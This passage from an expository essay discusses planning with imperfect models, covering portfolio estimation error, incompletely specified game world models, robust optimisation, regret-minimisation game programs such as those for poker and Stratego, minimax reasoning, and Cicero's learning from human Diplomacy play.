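where *μ* lists the expected returns, *Σ* describes how the returns vary together, and *c* is the investor's dislike of risk. A computer can solve this exactly, but for 25 assets somebody has to estimate 350 numbers. The financial researcher Richard Michaud called the method an "error-maximiser" in 1989. According to *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026), errors in the expected returns do far more damage than errors in *Σ*, and the expected returns are notoriously hard to estimate.

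*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 portfolio models, including several designed to cope with estimation error, with simply dividing the money equally among all the assets. Each model was estimated from past returns and tested on later ones. No model consistently beat equal division across the seven datasets.

*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the test on six of these datasets with returns up to 2023. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios, which divide a portfolio's average return above the safe interest rate by how much the return fluctuates. The middle column is the basic Markowitz portfolio, re-estimated each month from the previous ten years. The last column uses returns from the whole period, which no investor could have known at the time.

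| Assets | Equal shares | Optimised on past data | Optimised with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US S&P 500 index | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Countries | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| US market and two factor portfolios | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 20 groups of US shares and the market | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| The same 20 groups and four factor portfolios | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

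For the US industries, the optimiser scored 0.55 when it had the right numbers and 0.06 when it had to estimate them. The optimiser was equally good both times, so the whole difference came from the model. But on the last dataset, optimising from the same kind of estimates scored more than twice as high as equal shares. Gelmini and Uberti found no strategy that won on every dataset, though more strategies won on some datasets than in the original study.

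DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the optimiser would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before its estimates were good enough for it to outperform equal shares with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Equal shares win here because the estimates are poor. As *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) observes, equal shares can beat the estimated best portfolio while being far from the true best portfolio.

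The portfolio results are strong evidence for premise 4 where expected gains are small compared with random fluctuations. They are much weaker evidence for it in workshop scheduling, where one measurement of the press is nearly enough. Dividing money equally also requires judgement, since an investor has to choose which assets to include.

### A model that passed its check and lost

Models of share prices have errors everywhere because the prices are noisy. A planner can also lose with an almost perfect model if the model is missing one rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrated this with code world models, which are game programs written by language models. Developers usually accept such a program once it reproduces every move in a sample of random games.

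That check worked well for small games with complete rulebooks. Programs that passed it were also right, or very nearly right, about the positions that good players reach. To defeat the check, Aguilar Martín needed a rule that good players trigger often but random players rarely do. Five candidate rules for Connect Four failed because the ones that mattered also came up regularly in random play.

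A successful tiebreak for a small chess-like game gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive for 100 moves. Under the original rules, such a game is a draw. Random games usually end sooner, and the tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 (2.5%). Games between search programs lasted much longer, reaching the 100-move limit in 27.5% of cases in one measurement and 43% in another.

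Aguilar Martín then left the tiebreak out of the rulebook. A language model could still write a program that passed the check with 100% accuracy and was right about at least 98% of the positions its own search visited. To isolate the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín wrote a version of the game that lacked only the tiebreak and gave it to a search program, which played 2,400 games against an opponent that had the true rules. With draws counted as half a win, its win rate was 0.404, compared with 0.495 for a program that had the true rules and faced the same opponent. The missing rule therefore lowered the win rate by 0.091 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117).

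The deficit was larger when a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the programs. Nine of the 20 passed the check, and they scored 0.154 below the baseline, probably because they had other small flaws. With the complete rulebook, all 20 passed and the deficit was only 0.024.

The average harm from relying on the check follows a simple law:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^*N*

The play cost is the loss from omitting the rule, the rarity is the chance that a random game triggers it, and *N* is the number of random games in the check. The last factor is the probability that none of the *N* games triggers the rule, so the check misses it. With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%, a check of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, so the danger is 0.60 × 0.091, or about 0.055. With 100 games, the miss rate falls to 8% and the danger to about 0.007. Likewise, a firm that studied 20 foreign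 launches would have a 60% chance of finding no example of a problem that affects one launch in 40.

More games make the check more likely to detect the omission, but they did not lead the language models to repair it. Aguilar Martín gave a small and a large model 54 real moves that demonstrated the tiebreak and 12 rounds to revise their programs. Accuracy stalled at 95.9%, and neither model wrote the tiebreak rule. Examples from artificial positions did more harm than good, and the larger model's accuracy fell to 0.4%.

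Aguilar Martín also noticed that the error messages in an earlier experiment had left out the correct results, and fixed the messages. All 12 new programs still lacked the tiebreak, although nine got almost everything else right. When the rulebook included the tiebreak, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt, and the program played about as well as its opponent.

One sentence in the specification thus did what dozens of examples had not, which is good evidence for the specification thesis. But the language models had a rulebook that looked complete, and they may have relied on it too heavily. In one trial, Claude Sonnet identified the conflicting results but kept the draw on the grounds that it "already matched the specification". GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, has since worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games without any rulebook, so the failure to learn from examples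 is probably not permanent. Still, a planner given an authoritative but incomplete description may be worse at detecting what is missing than one given no description.

Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak because it would cause trouble, so the experiment doesn't show how common such rules are. The main comparison also fixed search at 600 simulations per move, so it measured the harm from the omission but not whether extra search would have increased or reduced that harm.

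A second game, Beacon, shows that a check on random games can fail completely. Each player must make eight safe moves, any mistake loses immediately, and the survivors then guess a hidden fact about each other. Random players reach the guess about once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín built a model that was wrong only about the guess. It passed a check of 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game between competent players exposed the error.

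Developers should therefore test a model in the situations its planner will seek out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that improvements have to come from how developers train the model, since nobody can tighten the simulation lemma's bound much further. In Beacon, though, Aguilar Martín could compare the model with the true game, while the appliance firm can compare its model with the real market only by entering it.

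### What protection costs

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat high estimates sceptically, by a calculated amount. In the simplest case, the planner replaces each estimate with

*m* + *k* × (estimate − *m*), where *k* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

Here *m* is the average value of plans of this kind, *τ* is how much their true values typically differ, and *σ* is the typical error of an estimate. If similar launches earn 2 million on average, and *τ* and *σ* are equal, an estimate of 10 million is corrected to 6 million. The correction changes the expected values but not the ranking of plans when every estimate is equally reliable. If some estimates are much less reliable, it can move a poorly understood plan with a very high estimate below a familiar plan with a modest one.

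The adjustment removes the curse if its numbers are right. Ben-Haim asks where a planner is supposed to get them. A restaurant chain with 400 branches can work them out from its records, but a firm going abroad for the first time has to guess.

Robust optimisation requires less. The planner lists a set of models that might be true, finds the worst result of each plan across the set, and picks the plan whose worst result is best. In Ben-Haim's simple case this amounts to ranking plans by

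estimate − *h* × uncertainty,

where *h* is how much error the planner wants to withstand. Suppose exporting is worth 7 million with an uncertainty of 1 million, and a factory is worth 10 million with an uncertainty of 6 million. With *h* = 0 the factory wins. With *h* = 1 it scores 4 against 6 for exporting, and the decision changes at *h* = 0.6. If the original estimates were right, this caution costs the firm 3 million.

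The method does not determine the value of *h*. As the uncertainty in the model grows without limit, the robust portfolio approaches equal shares, according to *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*. A planner that cautious would gain almost nothing from search. Robust optimisation also protects only against errors included in the set, so it would not have helped with the tiebreak if every model in the set had left it out.

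A planner can also keep its current plan until a new one has proved better. *MemTrial* (2026) describes this approach, safe policy improvement, as adopting a new policy only when it beats a baseline with high confidence. The drawback is delay, since confirming small improvements in a company's acquisitions would take centuries.

The last protection is to plan less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, generated 1,000 random planning problems, each with ten states and two actions. They estimated a model of each problem from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour, found the best policy in that model for various values of *g*, and scored each policy in the true problem with *g* = 0.99. The loss was high when the planner looked only at immediate rewards, fell as it looked further ahead, and then rose again,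 so planning with the true value of 0.99 was usually a mistake. The best horizon grew longer with more data.

The explanation is overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as real patterns. If the planner considers only the immediate reward, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so errors in them can't mislead it. With a long horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in problems of this size could be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. A small error in the estimated probabilities can then make a bad policy look best.

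Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a correct model and limited search. On a problem too large to solve exactly, the program did best at an intermediate depth, and that depth increased as they raised the number of simulated futures from 5,000 to 100,000. A planner can choose its horizon by building a model from part of its data and testing the resulting policies on the rest. This method came close to the best fixed horizon at every data size.

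A short horizon leads to poor choices when the main rewards come late. If a factory costs 4 million and earns 1 million a year for ten years, a firm that counts only the first three years will reject it. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) reduces this problem by shortening the horizon only in situations where the model's accumulated error is large. That works if the planner can learn where its model is unreliable, which takes experience of those situations.

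### When more search helps and when it does harm

Ordinary random errors make search less effective but not useless. Suppose the true values of the available plans have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of *σ*. The best-looking of *n* plans has an average true value of *M*(*n*)/√(1 + *σ*²), where *M*(*n*) is the figure from the optimizer's curse, which is 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

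| Size of the errors, *σ* | 10 plans | 100 plans | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.03 |

More search improves the result in every row, so if premise 4 means that search over a bad model is worthless, it is wrong about errors of this kind. With ten plans and an error of 3, searching a hundred times as many plans raises the real result from 0.49 to 1.03. Reducing the error to 1 instead, still with ten plans, raises it to 1.09. If errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, that reduction takes nine times as much data, and a company may well find a hundredfold increase in computing cheaper. Search also adds more when the model is better, since the same hundredfold increase adds 1.20 with an error of 1 and 0.54 with an error of 3.

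Extra search does nothing once the solver has found the best plan in its model, as with the nine-hour workshop schedule and the Markowitz portfolio. It also doesn't improve the real result when the plans being compared are equally good and differ only in how wrongly the model scores them.

Search does harm when worse plans also have less reliable estimates. Suppose the appliance firm knows that exporting is worth exactly 1. It also considers novel plans that are worth 0, but its estimates of their value have a standard error of 1. If it considers one novel plan, it chooses exporting 84% of the time, so its average result is 0.84. If it considers ten, at least one usually looks better than exporting, and the average falls to 0.18. With 100, the average falls almost to zero, while the estimated value of the chosen plan keeps rising. This is related to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes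 less reliable once people aim for it.

The firm could prevent this by discounting the novel plans, if it knew their estimates were unreliable. If it doesn't know, it can evaluate the winning plan again using only new data, for instance by trying it in one town. The new estimate wasn't used to choose the plan, so the optimizer's curse doesn't inflate it, but the firm has to pay to collect the new data.

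## Hidden information under known rules

A planner can have an entirely correct model and still not know which state it is in. Companies and armies hide a great deal from each other, so a strategic planner must cope with hidden facts even if it knows all the rules. Programs already do this well in several games, beating the best human players even though most of the position is hidden.

### Information sets and belief states

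An information set is a group of situations that the player to move cannot tell apart. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, each player gets two private cards, so a player who knows only their own cards can narrow the opponent's hand to 1,225 pairs. Those 1,225 deals form one information set, and the player must choose each action with the same probability in all of them.

A belief state gives each possible state a probability. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) mentions the problem of deciding when to feed a baby, whose hunger is not directly visible. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 30% chance that the baby is hungry, and that hungry babies fuss 80% of the time and others 20%. If the baby fusses, Bayes' rule raises the 30% to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The belief state summarizes everything in the baby's day that bears on what happens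 next, so a planner can use beliefs as if they were visible states.

An opponent makes this harder, because what a bet reveals depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which the opponent can change. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates the danger with a coin game. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. Player 2 pays player 1 one unit if both choose heads, two if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads two-thirds of the time, and player 1 wins 2/3 of a unit on average.

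Suppose player 1 assumes that player 2 will stick to those odds. Heads earns 2/3 × 1 and tails earns the same amount, 1/3 × 2, so always choosing heads looks as good as any other strategy. But player 2 can respond by always choosing tails, and player 1 then wins nothing. The exploitability of "always heads", which is how much a best-responding opponent gains compared with equilibrium play, is therefore 2/3. To avoid this, a solver has to work out both players' strategies together.

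### Why a good player bluffs

*The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, describes a very simple model of a bluff. The bettor holds either a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only the bettor knows which. Suppose the pot holds 1 and the bet is 1. After a bet, the other player can fold and give up the pot, or call, which means matching the bet and comparing hands.

Let *b* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins 2 against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 against a strong hand, so on average it earns

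2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1.

Folding earns 0. The other player should always call if *b* is more than one-third and always fold if it is less. At exactly one-third, calling and folding earn the same on average, so the bettor bluffs once for every two strong bets.

Now let *c* be the chance of a call. With a losing hand, a bluff wins 1 if the other player folds and loses 1 if they call, so on average it earns (1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*. This is zero when *c* is one-half, so if the other player calls half the time, the bettor gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

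If the bettor has the winning hand a quarter of the time, one bluff for every two strong bets means bluffing with one losing hand in six, the same figure as in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*. The bettor wins an average of 0.375 per hand this way. A bettor who never bluffed would win only 0.25, because the opponent would fold to every bet, and one who always bet would lose 0.25, because the opponent would always call. The calculation requires only the pot, the bet and the chance of a strong hand, which the deck determines, and no insight into the opponent's character.

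### Learning from regret

Real poker has far too many information sets for anyone to solve these equations by hand. Programs find the frequencies by practice, using a rule called regret matching. A player's regret for an action, *R*(*a*), is how much more it would have earned so far by always taking that action. In the next round, the player takes action *a* with probability

*R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*a′*),

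where *R*⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum covers all the available actions. If no regret is positive, the player chooses at random.

Suppose the caller in the one-bet game starts with even odds and faces a bluff followed by two strong bets.

| Bet | Chance of calling | Bettor's hand | Caller's average result | Total regret for not calling | Total regret for not folding |
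|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | bluff | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 100% | strong | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | strong | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | | | | |

The caller's strategy keeps swinging from one extreme to the other, even in longer runs, but its average over all rounds settles down. Suppose player 1 has won an average of *v* per round, so player 2 has lost *v*, and neither has an average regret above *e*. Then no fixed strategy would have won player 1 more than *v* + *e* per round against player 2's average strategy, and no fixed strategy for player 2 would have held player 1's average strategy below *v* − *e*. If both players now switch to their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2*e* by deviating. The argument requires one player's gain to be the other's loss, so it doesn't extend to games with more than two players or with shared interests.

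In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues extended this to games with many decisions. Their method, counterfactual regret minimization, has four steps.

1. The program starts with equal probabilities for every action at every information set.
2. At each information set, it calculates how much more each action would have earned than its current mix of actions. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player were trying to get there.
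3. It adds the result to a running total of regret for that action.
4. It sets new probabilities by regret matching and repeats the process.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. The program can therefore reduce the regret at each information set separately, and its average strategy approaches equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A later version, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero after each round. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its error in practice roughly halves when the rounds double.

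For a form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands, which cut the game from about 10^18 states to 1.65 × 10^12. After two billion rounds, which took just under 14 days on four processors, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the program. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure applies only to the simplified game, because grouping the hands deliberately introduced an error into the model that an opponent in the real game could exploit.

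### From poker to Stratego

Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both computed a strategy in advance with forms of counterfactual regret minimization and refined it by search during play. Their search worked because poker has little hidden information. A player can hold only 1,326 different hands, while Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

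Three newer programs have coped with much more hidden information. GPUs are the chips that most AI developers use for training.

| Program | Game | Human opponent | Wins–losses | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuro (June 2025) | Fog of War chess | the top-ranked player | 16–4 | a consumer computer |
| Ataraxos (November 2025) | Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four times world champion | 15–1, with 4 draws | 16 GPUs for a week and 4 for four days |
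| Generals.io agent (June 2026) | Generals.io | the two strongest players | 189–67 and 32–18 | 4 GPUs for seven days |

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) explains why poker methods fail there. Those methods have to consider every position the opponent might think possible, every position the opponent might think the player thinks possible, and so on. This chain includes at most 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player hold'em, but it can reach 10^18 positions in Fog of War chess.

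Obscuro cuts the chain short by dropping a position once it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. This shortcut can discard relevant positions, but it worked well in practice. The program keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred of them for each search. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 games against other human players and scored 85% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. Extra search time helped throughout, though by less and less. With twice as much time per move as its opponent, Obscuro scored 56.4% against a version of itself given a sixteenth of a second and 52.3% against a version given eight seconds.

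The Stratego program Ataraxos has to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, because it can't list all 10^33 possible arrangements. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) trained one network through self-play and used those games to train another to predict the opponent's pieces. The program could look up the actual pieces in those games. Niemeijer had three weeks to find weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training cost less than $8,000. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

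Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces and simulates what follows, with its own network playing both sides. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the search guessed the hidden pieces as if the opponent had been playing at random, the rating was 2,148, so poor guesses removed more than half the gain. Sokota and colleagues also removed a penalty that keeps the search close to the trained strategy, and the rating fell to 1,733, far below the 2,095 it had without search. The unrestrained search had exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents don't share. Premise 4 of the specification thesis, that more search over a wrong model helps little or does harm, therefore applies even in a game with perfectly known rules, because the model also includes a guess about the other player.

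Generals.io is a fast war game on a grid. Players see only their own territory and the cells next to it, and win by capturing the enemy's hidden general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that one part of its agent's network seemed to track the general's location. After first contact with the enemy but before the general came into view, this part focused on the correct block of nine cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the game's public server, but lost about a quarter of its games against the strongest human.

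### Why the theory looks so much worse

Complexity theory seems to rule out all this. When the state is visible, a planner can find the best policy efficiently by working backwards from the last step. When the state is hidden, the best action may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are about 10^18 histories after 30 steps.

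Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning with a partly hidden state over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Such planning is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, a class that includes all of NP and probably much harder problems. With no limit on the number of steps, some questions become undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. One is whether a planner can reach a goal with more than a given probability, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024).

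Like NP-hardness, these results concern the worst case, while Ataraxos only has to play Stratego. Stratego games also end, and even when a problem has no last step, a planner that values later rewards less can ignore the distant future. With a discount of 1% per period, everything after the first 460 periods is worth at most 1% of the maximum total.

The programs also only have to beat people, not a perfect opponent. Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by a wide margin, but nobody has computed how much a perfect opponent could win from it, and the game is too large for that calculation.

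A further reason is that play tends to reveal hidden facts. Every Stratego battle reveals both pieces, and in Fog of War chess the number of possible positions can fall from millions to hundreds within a few moves. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) showed that informative observations make planning much easier. Dobson and colleagues weakened the condition on observations, requiring only that, whatever the true state is, the planner can guess it correctly from the latest observation with at least some fixed probability.

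If that probability is 10%, any 44 observations have a 99% chance of including at least one correct guess. The planner doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep track of how long ago the last right one probably was, and it needs little detail from before then. The time needed to find a nearly optimal plan then grows roughly like *K*^(log *K*) for a problem of size *K*, instead of exponentially. For a size of 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps instead of 10^301. This is still far too many, so the theorem helps explain why some problems are easier than others, but not how the game programs need only seconds. It also covers only a single planner with no opponent. *Revelations* (2024) likewise identifies problems without a time limit that programs can solve exactly, but finds that they are close to undecidable ones. Adding an opponent is one of the changes that can make them undecidable.

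### An army with an unknown number of pieces

All these programs could simulate the process that produced the hidden facts. Obscuro could list the possible positions because the rules of chess generate them, and Ataraxos could practise guessing because its simulator held the answers. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in their simulator, it matched the official game on every cell at every turn. The complexity results also depend on knowing the process, since Dobson and colleagues assume that the planner knows the starting probabilities, what each action leads to, how observations arise and what earns a reward.

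Sokota and colleagues name military conflict as a setting with hidden information, but they expect practical AI only where people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Military intelligence is a good test of how much that excludes. A Stratego player doesn't know where the opponent's highest-ranking piece is, but does know that there is exactly one and what it can capture. The opponent can't pretend to have extra pieces, because the rules give each side forty. An intelligence analyst may not know how many brigades the enemy has or how well its new missile works. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with dummy equipment and false radio traffic, and German intelligence counted it as real.

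Some of these gaps matter less than others. In the one-bet game, calling half the time is right whenever the chance of a strong hand is below two-thirds, so the caller doesn't need to know that exact probability. A mistake about the stakes does more damage. If the pot is 3 but the caller thinks it is 1, they will call half the time when they should call three-quarters of the time. Each bluff then earns ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 on average, so the opponent can profit by bluffing with every losing hand. A general who misjudges how much the enemy wants a city faces the same problem.

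Solvers can handle part of this uncertainty. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to model uncertainty about a game's rules as hidden information in a larger game. Analysts list the forces the enemy might have and give each a probability, and the game begins with a random draw from that list. A list of 1,000 possible armies makes the game roughly 1,000 times larger, which is a small increase for methods that already handle 10^33 arrangements. This weakens the specification thesis wherever analysts can write a reasonable list.

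However, no deck determines those probabilities, and self-play can't correct them, because the program practises only against armies drawn from the analysts' list. A weapon missing from that list gets zero probability. Search methods designed to be safe against any opponent don't remove the problem either. The one that Kubicek and colleagues build on assumes nothing about the opponent's earlier choices, but it still relies on the probabilities of chance events.

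Some military problems are much closer to Stratego. A navy searching for a familiar class of submarine in well-charted waters knows roughly how fast it can travel and how far away sonar can detect it, so the navy can build a useful simulator. Dobson and colleagues point out that a planner who can't change how a situation develops may still be able to measure it better. For example, satellite images help an army count the enemy's tanks, although they show much less about how well the crews would fight.

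## Opponents who adapt

An army that knows how many tanks its enemy has must still guess where the enemy will send them, and the enemy's choice may depend on where it expects the army to be. Premise 5 of the specification thesis is that other agents change their behaviour, so a planner's model of them becomes outdated. In one kind of game, though, a planner can do well without modelling its opponent's behaviour.

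### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty of forecasting with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, follows in a special train and has to choose between the same two stations. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought that no amount of knowledge could end this chain of reasoning and somebody would have to make an arbitrary decision.

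The mathematician John von Neumann proved a theorem in the same year that breaks it. When the two men wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) together, they gave the chase these payoffs for Moriarty, and Holmes's are the same with the sign reversed:

| | Holmes stays on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

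Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes and −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent. He scores 0 if Holmes is still loose in England.

Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *p*. He averages 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) if Holmes stays on the train to Dover and 100(1 − *p*) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. The two averages are equal, at 40, when *p* is 0.6. Holmes can similarly calculate that if he gets off at Canterbury 60% of the time, Moriarty averages 40 at either station. Each man could publish his percentages without losing anything, as long as he kept the result of his random draw secret. Holmes still has a 48% chance of meeting Moriarty, but Moriarty can't lower Holmes's average payoff by reasoning more cleverly.

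Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every game of the same kind. If *p* and *q* are the two players' randomized strategies and *u*(*p*, *q*) is the first player's average payoff, then

max over *p* of min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*).

The left side is what the first player can guarantee against any opponent, and the right side is the most the second player has to concede. The theorem requires exactly two players, one of whom gains whatever the other loses, and a finite list of moves with known payoffs. Under those conditions, an equilibrium strategy keeps its guaranteed average payoff however the opponent adapts, so premise 5 doesn't apply to a planner that aims only for that average.

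### A third player, or a partner

The guarantee no longer holds when a third player joins. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. Tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium strategy, and everyone averages zero. But two of the players can secretly agree to show the same side, which they pick at random each time. The third then differs from them half the time, pays 2 when that happens, and loses 1 per round on average. The equilibrium doesn't prevent this because it only ensures that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

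This may matter less in practice than in theory. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without a theoretical guarantee against losing, but the rules of poker forbid collusion. Companies can form alliances, and two local rivals may merge to keep the appliance firm out.

Shared interests cause a different problem, which is that a game may have several equilibria. Suppose the firm and a toolmaker could both switch to a new battery that fits each other's products. The payoffs, in millions, are the firm's and then the toolmaker's:

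| | Toolmaker switches | Toolmaker keeps the old battery |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm switches** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Firm keeps the old battery** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

It is an equilibrium for both companies to switch, and also for both to keep the old battery, because in either case neither gains by changing its choice alone. In a third equilibrium, each switches with probability 0.6, and both average only 6. If the firm's solver returns the first equilibrium and the toolmaker's returns the second, the firm earns nothing, although both programs have solved the game correctly. The firm should switch only if it thinks the toolmaker is more than 60% likely to switch, since 10 × 0.6 = 6. The table doesn't show how likely the toolmaker is to switch.

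Game theorists have looked for a rule to choose between equilibria. Both companies earn more if they both switch, but a company that has no idea what the other will do is better off keeping the old battery, because at even odds switching averages 5. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave priority to the higher payoff in 1988, but Harsanyi later changed his mind. Two real companies would probably talk and sign a contract. This would settle the matter by adding information and commitment to the game, which more search could not do.

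### What Cicero learned from people

Diplomacy, a game of conquest with private negotiations, has both complications. Its seven players need allies, and a program that practises only with copies of itself may learn customs that nobody else follows. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, where the minimax theorem applies. In the full game without messages, it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with how programs trained on human games played. The researchers took this as evidence that self-play in Diplomacy has several equilibria, and that self-play alone might not be enough.

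Their next major program, Cicero (2022), therefore started from people. The company, by then called Meta, had records of more than 125,000 online games, about 40,000 of them with the players' messages. Cicero used these to learn what people tend to do and say. When it planned, it gave each action a probability proportional to

*h*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *h*(*a*) is how likely a person would be to choose action *a*, *Q*(*a*) is the action's estimated value, and λ sets how closely to follow human habits. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another, worth 1 more, only 10%. With λ = 1 the program picks the better move 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.2 it picks it 94% of the time. The program could use the same formula to predict the other players, who also look for good moves but in a human way.

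Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people, most of whom thought it was human. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

This is good evidence for premise 3, that a planner needs observations as well as computation. Facebook's researchers had the complete rules of the board and a lot of computing power, but the rules didn't include the customs of human players. People had already recorded those customs for other reasons, though, so a language model probably begins with a fair idea of how people bargain and only has to learn how a particular partner differs.

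### Safe play and its price

Even in a two-player game with opposed interests, equilibrium play often fails to profit from the opponent's mistakes. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury 60% of the time, Moriarty averages 40 even if he foolishly goes to the same station every time. Suppose Holmes has studied Moriarty and expects him to go to Dover with probability 0.8. The table shows Moriarty's average payoff, which Holmes wants to keep low.

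| Chance that Holmes gets off at Canterbury | If Holmes's estimate is right | If Moriarty has anticipated him |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 30 | 70 |
| 100% | 20 | 100 |

For every point Holmes can gain by trusting his estimate, he can lose three if Moriarty anticipates him. He should therefore trust it only if he is more than 75% sure that Moriarty won't. In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling turned this reasoning into a general method for poker programs. The program assumes that its opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise responds in the most damaging way. Raising that probability makes the program's strategy more profitable but less safe.

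Premise 5 is therefore right about exploiting an opponent. The planner's model of the opponent may stop being accurate as soon as the opponent notices what the planner is doing, and the opponent may act predictably for a while to set a trap.

Language models exploit opponents very well when told the opponent's strategy. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator of new two-player betting games, which language models can't have memorized how to play. In one game, the deck has eight cards, players can pay to peek at each other's hands, and a king in the right hand triggers an offer to swap cards. Twelve language models played over 40,000 matches across 50 such games. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, but its lead over the next three was within the margin of error.

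In a separate experiment, the language models played against fixed programs. Knowing the program's strategy raised their margin by an average of 0.72 chips per game. On five games small enough to solve, the researchers scored each language model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it knew the strategy, which is within sampling error of perfect play, and 0.81 when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. Since the rules were the same in both conditions, the whole difference came from not knowing the opponent's strategy, as the specification thesis predicts.

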